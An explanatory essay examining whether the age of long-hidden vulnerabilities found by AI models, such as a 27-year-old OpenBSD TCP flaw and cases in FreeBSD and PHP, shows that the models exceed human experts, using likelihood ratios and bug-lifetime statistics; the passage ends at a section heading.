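# Long-undiscovered bugs as evidence that an AI model exceeds human experts

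## The argument from old bugs, and the case that made it famous

A bug is an error in a computer program. Some bugs, called vulnerabilities, would let an attacker crash a machine, take control of it or steal its data. Vulnerabilities can sit unnoticed in widely used software for years. In 2026 AI models found several that had been there for decades, and many people took the age of these bugs as evidence of the models' skill. They reasoned that if human experts overlooked a flaw for 25 years and a model then found it, the model must be better at the work than they are. This inference is intuitive, but it depends on a number of assumptions, any of which could be wrong even if the others are right.

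### How people and programs look for flaws

The most direct method is the code audit, in which people read source code (the text that programmers write) and look for mistakes. OpenBSD, a free operating system common in firewalls and routers, built its reputation on these audits. The OpenBSD project describes a team of six to twelve auditors who have worked through every critical component, file by file, since the summer of 1996. They often recheck code that colleagues have already audited, particularly when someone discovers a new class of error. In the first year or so they fixed thousands of security problems. After that they found fewer, and the problems they still find tend to be "significantly more obscure or complicated".

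In static analysis, a program searches source code for patterns of error without running it. The search is easy to repeat, but it catches only errors that fit the patterns its designers thought to describe. For example, OpenBSD's log shows that in April 2024 a developer followed up warnings from an analyser named smatch and corrected the indentation in the file that handles incoming internet connections, the same file that contained the flaw that made headlines two years later.

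In fuzzing, a tester feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes, without needing to read the code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, which researchers have tested with millions of random video files. A crash proves that something is wrong, while a suspicion from reading the code does not. But random inputs rarely meet very specific conditions, so fuzzing can miss bugs that depend on them.

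A large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text and code, can combine these methods. On its own it only produces text, so researchers surround it with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, files and instructions and launches many attempts, called runs. Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold. They put the program and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave the model a paragraph of instructions that essentially told it to find a vulnerability. In a run, the model typically reads code, identifies a possible bug, runs the program to test for it, and reports either a bug with a demonstration or no bug.

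Two additions make the search efficient. The model first ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain something interesting. Each run then focuses on a different file, starting with the most promising. At the end, a fresh copy of the model judges whether the bug in each report is real and worth attention.

### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

Carlini and colleagues work at Anthropic, the AI company that announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Instead of releasing the model generally, the company gave access to a limited group of firms and software maintainers so that they could repair their systems first. The oldest vulnerability in the accompanying report was 27 years old and in OpenBSD. The press covered it prominently, and Fortune (2026) listed it first among the model's achievements.

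The flaw concerns TCP, the set of rules by which computers send most data over the internet. The sender numbers the bytes, and the receiver reports how far the unbroken sequence has reached. Suppose bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20 arrive but 11 to 14 are lost. Under the original rules, the receiver can acknowledge only the first ten, and the sender repeats everything after them. An extension proposed in 1996, called selective acknowledgement (SACK), lets the receiver report that it also has 15 to 20, so the sender repeats only the four missing bytes. OpenBSD added SACK in 1998.

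OpenBSD uses these reports to keep a list of holes, the ranges that the other machine still lacks. Each report gives the start and end of a range that the machine has received. The code goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any hole that the range fills. If the range reveals a gap beyond everything reported before, the code also adds a hole at the end of the list.

Before doing any of this, the code checked that the end of the range was plausible, but it never checked the start. A reader who noticed this would have had little reason to worry, because a report that bytes −5 to 10 have arrived has the same effect as a report that bytes 1 to 10 have arrived.

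Further down, the code has a step that looks dangerous but unreachable. To add a new hole, the code attaches it to the last hole in the list through a pointer, a variable that holds an address in memory. If the walk has just deleted the only hole, the pointer is null, meaning that it points nowhere, and writing through it crashes the kernel, the core of the operating system. But this can happen only if the range starts at or before the start of the hole (so that the code deletes the hole) and also after the highest byte that the other machine has reported (so that the code adds a new one). That highest byte always lies beyond the hole, so no ordinary number can meet both conditions.

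But sequence numbers have only 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion the count starts again from zero. The code decides which of two numbers comes first by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. This amounts to placing the numbers on a circle and taking the shorter way round. On a clock face, 11 comes before 1 by this rule, because going forward from 11 to 1 takes only two hours. If the hole starts at 1 o'clock and the highest reported byte is at 3, then 8 comes before 1, because it is five hours from 8 forward to 1, and also after 3, because it is five hours from 3 forward to 8. A range that starts at 8 therefore meets both conditions, so the code deletes the only hole, tries to attach another to it, and crashes the machine. Genuine traffic never contains numbers so far apart, but the code accepts such a range because it doesn't check the start.

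Each part looks harmless on its own. The missing check does no damage, the dangerous step seems impossible to reach, and the comparison method is correct for every sequence number that a well-behaved machine sends. The programmers even left a reassuring comment beside the fatal line, reproduced in the patch from OpenBSD (2026): "Last hole is p (and it's not NULL)", where p is the pointer. To see the problem, an auditor has to doubt that comment and connect it with the missing check about a hundred lines earlier.

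At least two professionals came close to finding the bug. Plevinsky and Vainshtein (2019), in *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD*, studied this function for the security company Check Point and described how it verifies an incoming range. They found a different flaw, which let an attacker make the list of holes so long that the machine slowed severely. That flaw received a number in CVE, the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Check Point's advisory reproduces the code that adds a hole to the end of the list, including the comment about the pointer.

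Fuzzing was also unlikely to find the bug. If the start of the hole and the highest reported byte are 10,000 bytes apart, a random starting number from the full range satisfies both conditions at best once in about 430,000 tries, and only while the list contains exactly one hole. In *OpenBSD 7.9*, a review of the system's next release, Plura makes the same point about tests and doubts that the crash ever occurred in practice. OpenBSD's three-line fix rejects a range that starts too early and checks that the pointer is not null before using it. The project issued the fix on 25 March 2026, two weeks before the announcement, and classed it as a reliability fix.

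A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, from the same report, is similar. The program divides each video frame into numbered slices and reserves one very large number to mean "no slice here". Real video uses only a handful of slices, so no slice gets the reserved number unless somebody deliberately constructs a frame with enough slices to reach it. The underlying bug dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability, though Carlini and colleagues do not consider it a critical one. Automated tools had run the affected line five million times, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), but evidently never with the value that triggers the flaw.

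### The inference in five premises

Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and every human reviewer had missed the FFmpeg flaw, and that this points to "the qualitative difference that advanced language models provide". They also argue for testing a model on heavily audited code, where "almost all trivial bugs have been found and patched" and those that remain are almost by definition hard to find. Anthropic says AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Mythos*, a blog post from Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, responds to the objection that people could have found these bugs as well. It argues that people didn't find them, and that a 20-year-old bug is much harder to find than one from yesterday.

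Anthropic's wording leaves room above the model for the most skilled people, and the company cites benchmark scores and partners' results alongside the old bugs. The popular version of the argument drops the exception and leans on the age alone. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. The bug was old and nobody knew of it.
2. Such an age is unusual.
3. Capable people looked and missed the bug because it was beyond them.
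4. The model found it by ability, and not by greater effort, hints or memory.
5. What holds for this bug holds for the skill as a whole.

From these it follows that the model exceeds human experts at finding vulnerabilities.

The OpenBSD flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. This is strong but not conclusive evidence for premise 1, because an attacker who had found the flaw earlier would have had good reason to keep it secret. As for premise 2, whether twenty-seven years is a very long time for a flaw to survive depends on how long vulnerabilities ordinarily last.

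Premise 3 claims both that capable people searched and that difficulty defeated them. The first claim has some support. Besides the Check Point researchers, FreeBSD's developers had handled the code, since Saab (2004), in *cvs commit*, records that FreeBSD took its SACK bookkeeping from OpenBSD. OpenBSD's own developers had revised the file 426 times by January 2025. Yet most of those people were looking for something else, or were not looking for flaws at all. OpenBSD's most intense period of auditing ended in the first half of 1997, the year before the SACK code arrived. Even a careful reader who misses an error may have been capable of seeing it, just as proofreaders overlook misspellings of words they can spell.

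On premise 4, Carlini and colleagues offer an argument about memory. Tests that use known vulnerabilities cannot always separate skill from recall, and in a few such tests the model referred to published walkthroughs. The researchers say a zero-day cannot have appeared in the training data, so its discovery "must be genuine". This answers the simplest worry, that the model had read a report of the same bug. But the argument doesn't address effort, and the model may still have seen a very similar bug elsewhere.

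Premise 5 infers a general skill from one bug, which raises a problem of selection. Carlini and colleagues discuss three finds that they call particularly interesting, but more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched at the time and had to stay secret. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the published cases a "highlight reel" and asked how often the model had raised false alarms. They also expected the model to do worse on software unlike its training data, such as the software in industrial controllers and medical devices.

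A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) partly answered the question about false alarms. It reported that the model had flagged 6,202 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had by then examined 1,752 of them and found 90.6 per cent to be real. This is strong evidence that the model finds many real flaws, and it makes the OpenBSD find look much less like a fluke. It does not show how many flaws the model missed, or what skilled people would have found in the same code with the same resources.

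Because the argument needs every premise, moderate doubts about each add up. If each of the five premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 per cent. A model may well exceed human experts even if the age of a particular bug does not show it, and other evidence may establish it.

### Rival explanations and the likelihood ratio

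Four explanations for the find, other than the model's superior ability, come up repeatedly in the debate, and more than one can apply at once.

Effort is one possible explanation. The OpenBSD flaw came out of a thousand runs, and we don't know what a thousand patient readings by competent people would have found. Carlini and colleagues also emphasize scale when they discuss a third old bug, a 17-year-old vulnerability in FreeBSD that they describe as relatively straightforward. They conclude that models make it possible to search essentially every important file, including those a person would skip because "obviously someone would have checked that before".

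That remark also describes the second rival explanation, neglect. Code can be old, famous and important even though nobody has read it closely in years, and then even an obvious flaw can survive. People may also lack a motive to search. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the industry had never had trouble finding vulnerabilities and already had a pile of them that it doesn't fix. He was complaining about priorities, but if he is right about the pile, the survival of one more flaw is weak evidence that experts could not have found it.

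The third is that the model may have remembered the answer. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* argues that if the model's training data contained an earlier repair of the FreeBSD bug, the model merely retrieved it. FreeBSD's faulty code and MIT's version share an ancestor written in 2000. MIT repaired its version in 2007, and FreeBSD imported the unrepaired one the following year. Researchers call it contamination when training data contains an answer or a near copy of it. The dates show that contamination was possible here, but not that the discovery was only retrieval, because the model would still have had to recognise the same mistake in a different program. They also weaken the argument that a zero-day rules out memory, since a flaw can be unknown in one program and already public in a related one.

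The last factor is luck. A team that launches many runs against many programs will find some remarkable bugs, and those are the ones the public hears about. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know in advance which run will succeed.

Some evidence of real ability, unrelated to the bugs' age, weighs against these rival explanations. Before the Mythos announcement, Carlini had used an earlier Anthropic tool to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, one of them 23 years old. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes him as saying at a security conference, "I have never found one of these in my life before." Carlini is an experienced researcher, though Anthropic employs him, and his remark directly, if informally, compares a person with a model. Effort could still explain the difference, because the model could go through far more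 code than he could.

What is needed is a way to say how strongly a find favours one explanation over another, and the likelihood ratio provides it. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if its rival is true. With E for the evidence, H for the claim and R for the rival, it is

P(E | H) / P(E | R),

where P(E | H) means the probability of E if H is true. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds of H against R by this ratio.

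Suppose you lost a key in your house a month ago, and a visiting friend finds it. The claim is that your friend is unusually sharp-eyed. The rival explanation is that your friend has ordinary eyesight and spent the whole afternoon emptying drawers. A sharp-eyed friend might find the key on 60 visits out of 100, and an ordinary but persistent one on 40, so the likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. If you thought the two explanations equally probable beforehand, your confidence in the claim should rise only from 50 to 60 per cent. If your friend had spotted the key within a minute of arriving, the figures might be 30 in 100 for a sharp-eyed friend and 2 in 100 for an ordinary one. The ratio would then be 15, and your confidence in the claim should rise to about 94 per cent.

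The key had been missing for a month in both versions. The verdict changed because of how the friend found it and how well an ordinary person would have done in the same position. The same reasoning applies to the 27 years the OpenBSD bug went undiscovered. They are evidence of superior ability only to the extent that they make it less likely that an expert of ordinary skill would have found the bug with the same thousand runs, files and training data.

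## Whether the bug was really unknown

When people call an old bug undiscovered, they usually know only that nobody had published a report of it and that the maintainers had not fixed it. Perhaps nobody had ever noticed it. But someone may have found it and kept it secret, or reported it without anyone realising that it was dangerous. Programmers may have fixed the same mistake in a related copy of the code, or people may once have understood the problem and then forgotten it.

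An old bug is evidence that a model exceeds human experts only if nobody had noticed the bug before. If someone found it years ago and sold it, or described it on a public bug tracker, it was not beyond human experts, however old it was when the model reported it.

### Flaws that nobody knew and flaws that somebody kept

Nobody can prove that a flaw was unknown, but we can ask whether someone who found it would have had a reason to hide it. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write only a few bytes outside the proper area of memory, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to build a working attack on it. Anyone who had noticed it earlier would have gained little by hiding it and could have earned some credit by reporting it, so the lack of an earlier report is fairly good evidence that nobody knew. The 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw gave an outsider without an account full control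 of certain file servers. Governments and criminals could both use a flaw like that and would have reason to keep it secret, so seventeen years without a public report is much weaker evidence that nobody knew.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined how long zero-days stay secret, using a collection of a kind outsiders rarely see. According to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), the collection held more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, and 40 per cent of them were still unknown to the public. Their average life expectancy, which Defense Daily's *RAND study finds zero day software vulnerabilities lifespan almost seven years* defines as the time from first private discovery to public disclosure, was 6.9 years. The median time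 to develop a working exploit, a program or method that attacks through the flaw, was 22 days, so somebody could have had one for most of the years before disclosure.

Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that after a year, outsiders had discovered only about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a given stockpile. But Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard that in his experience the average shelf life was closer to one year and the maximum was three.

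The RAND figures have limits, some of which Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* sets out in discussing how the US government decides which flaws to disclose. The collection is small and may not be typical. It also records only when a flaw became public, so it misses any second finder who kept quiet, and the true rate of rediscovery could be higher. Because somebody had found every flaw in the collection, the study can't be used to estimate what share of old bugs were secretly known. It does show that flaws can stay secret for years, and the people who could correct a claim that "nobody knew" have every reason to stay silent.

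### What PHP's developers had already seen

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs nearly 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found them with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, was wrong about one of the two flaws when writing that the discovery proves AI can uncover critical flaws that "humans missed for decades".

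This flaw, CVE-2026-109618, involves PHP's limit on how much memory a single request may use. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a request that reached the limit at the wrong moment could leave half-built internal data behind, and PHP could later treat that data as valid. This understandably attracted little alarm, because a request that runs out of memory looks like a nuisance that the limit has just dealt with.

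A core developer spotted the problem in 2024 while the team was fixing another one found by an external security audit, according to the Foundation's account as summarised in *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). Someone worked out in theory how an attacker might use the flaw, but nobody found a concrete way to do it, and clearer problems took priority. The security team drafted several fixes and found a serious drawback in each. One would have broken existing programs, another would have given attackers a new way to knock servers offline, and a third would have required changes to thousands of third-party extensions. The work stalled and restarted for months.

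The security firm Calif, which reported the flaws in August 2026, gives a slightly different account. According to its *php2shell* (2026), the auditors themselves found the out-of-memory problem, and it went unrepaired because nobody had proved that an attacker could exploit it. The Foundation knows its own deliberations better than Calif does, and its statement, quoted by Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, gives both reasons, that there was no known route to an attack and that the choice between repairs was painful. On either account, people had seen the faulty behaviour two years before the AI-assisted discovery. They also had modest resources, since the audit lasted two months and, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), a tight budget confined it to the most critical parts.

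By 2024 the developers at least suspected danger. A report from 2020 is a clearer example of a problem that nobody recognised. A user told the PHP project that certain long variables could exhaust the memory and leave temporary files behind. Calif calls the report "seemingly harmless" and writes that it got little attention at the time, but considers the 2024 finding a rediscovery of the same issue.

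The developers lacked a demonstration. Calif started its audit at the end of July 2026, as part of an OpenAI programme for securing widely used software, and soon asked for an urgent meeting. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) recounts that Calif's researchers had a small working exploit, and that everyone agreed the problem was real once the PHP team saw it. Building it was a considerable achievement. Researchers at Wiz, one of several teams that reported the same flaws, described "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". The case is therefore good evidence that people working with AI can turn a suspected weakness into a proven one within two weeks, but the memory flaw, at least, is poor evidence that AI notices what people cannot. The Foundation does not trace the other flaw, in PHP's error handling, back to 2024, so Sabin's description may fit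 that one.

The idea behind the attack was even older. In 2004 the security researcher Stefan Esser found a flaw in the way PHP handled its memory limit, and he thought it too serious to publish his exploit. Two commercial firms, CORE and Immunity, later built private exploits. The flaw found in 2026 was a different one, but a few skilled people had already learned from Esser's that this part of PHP was dangerous. By 2026 that lesson was mostly forgotten. Calif did not expect to find anything critical, because by its account every lab had already run extensive AI-assisted audits of PHP. Its researchers, who now work with Esser, succeeded within days after "asking the right questions related to Stefan's earlier findings".

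So a person's memory guided the search, and earlier AI-assisted searches without that guidance had apparently missed the flaw. Knowledge can also be written down without the people who need it knowing it exists. Mathematicians, for example, sometimes discover that a problem listed as open was solved long ago.

### The FreeBSD flaw and MIT's repair

The FreeBSD flaw, CVE-2026-4747, is disputed because the bug was already known in a related copy of the code. The flaw is in a routine that checks the signature on messages to a file server. The routine copies part of each message into a 128-byte space without checking that it fits. FreeBSD's *rpcsec_gss* (2026), the note attached to the repair, points out that this part can be up to 400 bytes long. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, which is called a buffer overflow and is among the best-known mistakes in computing. The bug does not involve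 the kind of circular arithmetic that hid the OpenBSD flaw.

The simplicity of the mistake worried Nicholas Carlini, who reported it to FreeBSD by email on 19 March 2026. The email appears in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, which the company made public in June. Carlini wrote that the flaw "feels like something that would have been caught", and that he was about 99 per cent sure he was right but still uneasy. An experienced researcher evidently expected competent people to be able to spot such an error, so it is a weak example of a bug beyond human ability, even though it had survived for 17 years.

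People also disagreed about which model had found the bug. FreeBSD's security advisory of 26 March (FreeBSD, 2026) credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". Claude is a family of Anthropic models, so this does not identify the specific one. Twelve days later, Anthropic attributed the find to Mythos Preview. In an early version of its post, the blog flyingpenguin took the missing model name as a sign that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the flaw first. It revised the post on 21 April, after Carlini wrote to say that he had used Mythos Preview. The attribution to Mythos rests on the word of Carlini and his employer, Anthropic. There is no strong reason to doubt it, since Anthropic had not yet announced the model in March and was unlikely to name it in a public advisory.

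The correction did not address the charge of contamination, which is that Mythos merely retrieved MIT's 2007 fix. The blog asserts that the fix was in the training data but does not show that it was. That is a reasonable guess because MIT's code is public. But a model does not retain everything in its training data, and only Anthropic can check what the data contained. A direct test would be to ask the model, without showing it any code, what MIT changed in this routine in 2007 and why. flyingpenguin reports no such test.

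Another piece of evidence in the same post counts against the charge. After the flaw became public, the security firm AISLE tried eight freely downloadable models on it, and all eight detected it. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at a time, a small number by current standards. A model that small is unlikely to have memorised a nineteen-year-old repair to one authentication library, and more probably recognised a common type of error. If so, the AISLE result supports flyingpenguin's argument that this find did not require exceptional ability, but it also suggests that Mythos could have found the flaw without having memorised MIT's repair.

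flyingpenguin further suggests that a person aimed the search at the faulty authentication code. The workflow that Carlini described to the blog was less specific. He took a scaffold that he had written for Linux, substituted FreeBSD and launched it. By the account in Anthropic's launch report, the model then spent several hours going through hundreds of files. A person chose the operating system, but nothing in either account shows that a person chose the file.

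Carlini also told the blog that the launch report presents this bug in its section on exploits, as an example of the attack that Mythos built. He did not offer its detection as the impressive part. Readers who take the bug's 17 years undiscovered as proof of exceptional detection are claiming more than he does.

### What memory would and would not explain

Carlini and colleagues argue that a zero-day cannot have been in the training data, but this holds only if nobody had reported the bug, and researchers can seldom be sure of that. PHP's public tracker held a relevant report for six years, so the report could have been in the training data of a model trained on public web pages. A fix to another copy of the same code is even harder to rule out, because it reveals the mistake without mentioning the other program that still contains it.

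Remembering MIT's repair could explain why Mythos singled out this routine, but it would leave much of the work unexplained. Mythos would still have had to recognise the routine in FreeBSD's version, notice that the repair was missing, and check that no other part of the program kept the length within bounds. FreeBSD does check the length earlier, but that check allows 400 bytes, far more than the space can hold. MIT's repair also could not have supplied the exploit, which depended on details of FreeBSD's own kernel.

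Human experts rely on memory in the same way. OpenBSD's auditors reread code they have already checked when someone discovers a new class of error, and Calif started from Esser's work when it attacked PHP. Carlini and colleagues credit the success of language models partly to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs", and note that most people who find and exploit vulnerabilities also reuse known types. Recognising a known type of mistake in new code is a large part of the skill, so it would be odd to disqualify a model for doing it.

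However, if the model recalled MIT's repair, it should be compared with an expert who can check FreeBSD's code against the repaired version line by line. Such an expert would probably find the FreeBSD flaw quickly. The model's find would then show that it has more knowledge than any one person, which is a real advantage, since nobody has read the repair history of every important program. But people could match much of that advantage with a good search tool, and the find would not show that the model can find errors that experts can't.

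Researchers could measure how much memory contributes by collecting flaws of similar difficulty and comparing how often a model finds those related to a publicly repaired flaw with how often it finds the rest. If it found 40 out of 100 in the first group and only 10 out of 100 in the second, memory would explain much of its success in the first group. If the figures were 40 and 35, memory would matter little.

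Carlini and colleagues apply a rougher form of this reasoning to exploits. They had Mythos attack Linux flaws that were already public, and they concede that it may conceivably have drawn on prior knowledge. They doubt this because these exploits were about as sophisticated as the ones Mythos wrote for unknown flaws. The comparison is sensible, but readers could not check it because most of the exploits for unknown flaws were still secret at the time.

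### How to date a bug

Even when a bug was truly unknown, its age depends on the starting point. Large software projects keep a version history that records every change to the code, called a commit, and its date. To date a bug, a researcher finds the faulty lines and traces them back to the commit that made them faulty. In the email, Carlini traces the FreeBSD flaw to a commit of 3 November 2008, which first brought this authentication code into the kernel, and the developers name the same commit in their repair note. A vulnerability's lifetime is the time from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it. For this flaw, which was repaired in March 2026, that is a little over 17 years and four months.

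The date is precise, but the bug's age could also be counted from other points. Users did not receive the code until FreeBSD 8.0 was released. If flyingpenguin is right about the code's ancestry, the mistake may go back to the common ancestor of the FreeBSD and MIT versions, which would make it about 26 years old.

The FFmpeg flaw is seven years older if we count from the original error rather than from when it became a vulnerability. The error, which lets a real slice receive the number reserved for "no slice here", entered the code in 2003 with support for the H.264 video format. It became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code.

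The error was about 23 years old when Mythos found it, and it had been a vulnerability for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues used the smaller number, which is fairer. An auditor who read the code in 2007 and moved on had overlooked fragile programming, but the vulnerability did not exist yet, so the years before 2010 are not evidence of how well experts find vulnerabilities.

Journalists' figures for the PHP flaws differ even more. Sabin wrote that both had existed for decades, while Tom's Hardware described "a two-year-old bug that stumped human developers". Sabin counted from when the faulty code was introduced, and Tom's Hardware apparently from 2024, when developers noticed the problem. RAND's average of 6.9 years is counted from the day somebody privately found the flaw, so it cannot be compared with the OpenBSD bug's 27 years, which are counted from the commit that introduced the bug.

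## How long bugs normally live

Premise 2 is that a bug as old as the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is unusual. Several research teams have measured how long vulnerabilities last, using large collections of past cases, and found that very few last 20 years. But a search that finds a thousand vulnerabilities may well find some that old, and those are the ones the public hears about.

### Eleven projects and a four-year average

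Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, collected 5,914 CVEs from 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox, FFmpeg and PHP. They knew when each vulnerability was fixed because they could link it to the commits that fixed it. It was harder to establish when it was introduced, because developers rarely record which change introduced a vulnerability. Maintainers or other researchers had already traced the origin in 1,171 cases, and the team had to estimate the date for the rest.

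The team used a standard command, blame, to find the commit that last changed a given line of code. If a fix removed a line, they ran blame on that line. If it added a block, they usually ran it on the lines just before and after. These lines often came from several commits, so the team averaged the dates, giving more weight to commits that appeared more often. For example, if three of the lines dated from 2010 and one from 2014, the estimate would be 2011.

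The team checked this method against the 1,171 known cases. It overestimated lifetimes by 117 days on average, whereas an earlier method, which takes the most recent candidate date, underestimated them by 347 days. Single estimates were often wrong by years, so the researchers rely only on averages of at least 20 vulnerabilities. The method is therefore suitable for estimating typical lifetimes, but not for dating an individual bug.

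Across all the projects, the mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years. Half of the vulnerabilities lasted less than 1,078 days, or about three years. The mean for individual projects ranged from about two years in Chromium, the code Google's Chrome browser is built on, to almost nine in Tcpdump, a tool for recording network traffic.

Such differences arise partly because only old code can contain old bugs. In the four projects where the team made the comparison, average bug lifetimes closely followed the average age of the code. Across the whole collection, the mean lifetime of fixed bugs rose by about 43 days each year. Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025), in *Open Source, Open Threats?*, found a steeper rise in a different collection of 31,267 vulnerability reports, where average lifespans grew by 85 per cent between 2017 and 2024. Bug ages that once seemed remarkable are becoming more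 common simply because software is getting older.

### How much the answer depends on the software and the method

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter examined OpenBSD's vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2005 and concluded that the software was improving with age. Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), cite that study as finding an average vulnerability lifetime of more than two years.

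In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 2020. Half of the 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities they collected lasted more than 477 days, and a tenth lasted more than 2,655 days (7.3 years). Firefox's vulnerabilities lasted a median of 308 days.

However, Alexopoulos and colleagues give a median lifetime of 1,082 days for bugs in the same browser. The studies cover different years, and Shi and colleagues start the clock later. When a bug has several possible start dates, they take the latest and count from the next public release. They also treat all code written before Firefox 4.0 as if it dated from that version's release in March 2011. Estimates of how long a bug typically lasts in Firefox can therefore be ten months or three years, depending partly on how researchers date the start.

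Long lifetimes are normal for bugs in some security software. Blessing and colleagues studied 201 vulnerabilities in three cryptographic libraries, collections of code for encrypting data and checking identities. The median time from the release of the first affected version to the release of the fixed one was 4.2 years across the three libraries, and 12.4 years in Mozilla's library, NSS. The NSS figure is based on only 36 vulnerabilities, and the researchers partly had to estimate the affected versions by hand, but it suggests that a twelve-year-old bug in NSS is not unusual.

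GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) reports that bugs in packages from six programming ecosystems typically went 218 weeks, a little over four years, before disclosure. GitHub acknowledges that this is probably an overestimate, because public notices often list every earlier version as affected even when the bug first appeared much later.

The largest count, *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026), covers 125,183 Linux kernel bugs of every kind, only 158 of which had a CVE number. It identified them from the labels kernel developers use to mark the commit that a fix repairs. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years and the median 0.7 years. The oldest bug, a buffer overflow in code for managing network cards, had lasted 20.7 years, about as long as the kernel's current version history.

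### What a constant chance of discovery implies

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that someone finds a bug that is still hidden. If every bug has the same hazard rate and the rate never changes, lifetimes follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. The share of bugs that last longer than a time t is then

e^(−t/m),

where m is the mean lifetime and e is about 2.718. With a mean of 4.1 years, a hidden bug has about a 22 per cent chance of discovery in any given year.

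Alexopoulos and colleagues found that this curve fits their data well for lifetimes up to about 5,000 days, or 13.7 years. By the formula, half of all vulnerabilities should be gone after 1,041 days, compared with 1,078 in the data. At the nine points the team checked, from the shortest-lived tenth of vulnerabilities to the longest-lived, the curve and the data differed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

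Suppose that programmers introduce 1,000 bugs on the same day. On this model, about 90 are still hidden after ten years and about eight after twenty. All the bugs faced the same 22 per cent chance of being found each year, and these eight escaped by luck. In its twenty-first year, each is still as likely to be found as a new bug. So if hazard rates really are constant and equal, a bug's long survival is not evidence that it is hard to find.

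Applying the formula to the mean of each project shows how much the software matters:

| Software | Mean lifetime (days) | Share lasting over 10 years | Share lasting over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 758 | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| FFmpeg | 1,092 | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 | 12% | 1.5% |
| OpenSSL | 2,602 | 25% | 6% |
| PHP | 2,872 | 28% | 8% |
| All 11 projects | 1,501 | 9% | 0.8% |

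The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw is therefore more unusual than its age alone suggests. Only about 0.5 per cent of FFmpeg vulnerabilities should last that long. A 22-year-old PHP vulnerability would be less surprising, since about 6 per cent of PHP vulnerabilities should reach that age. These percentages are rough, because both ages lie beyond the range in which the formula fits well, but the difference between them is a good reason to compare a bug's age with the record of its own project.

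### The oldest of many finds

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was the oldest of the bugs that Anthropic chose to describe, out of a much larger number that its model had found. Its age is therefore less surprising than it would be for a single vulnerability picked at random. With the overall mean of 4.1 years, the formula gives a random vulnerability about a one in 700 chance of lasting that long.

The expected age of the oldest bug in a group is easy to work out. Imagine ten bugs with the same constant hazard rate, all introduced at once. Because there are ten to find, the first discovery takes on average only a tenth of the mean lifetime. Nine are left, so the next discovery takes a further ninth of the mean lifetime. This continues until one bug remains, which takes a full mean lifetime to find. For n bugs, the last discovery therefore comes on average after

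m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

If bugs live 4.1 years on average, the oldest of 10 finds should be about 12 years old, the oldest of 100 about 21, and the oldest of 1,000 about 31. Every tenfold increase in the number of finds adds about nine and a half years to the expected age of the oldest, even when the difficulty of the bugs and the skill of the searcher stay the same.

By May 2026, reviewers had confirmed nearly 1,600 of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview had reported in open-source software. For a group of that size, the formula predicts about two flaws older than 27 years, with the oldest at about 33. Both figures should be lower in practice, because much of the software did not exist 27 years ago. Even so, the age of the oldest flaw in such a large group is weak evidence of skill. The number of real flaws is much better evidence, and would be just as impressive if the oldest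 flaw were only 15 years old.

### Where the formula breaks down

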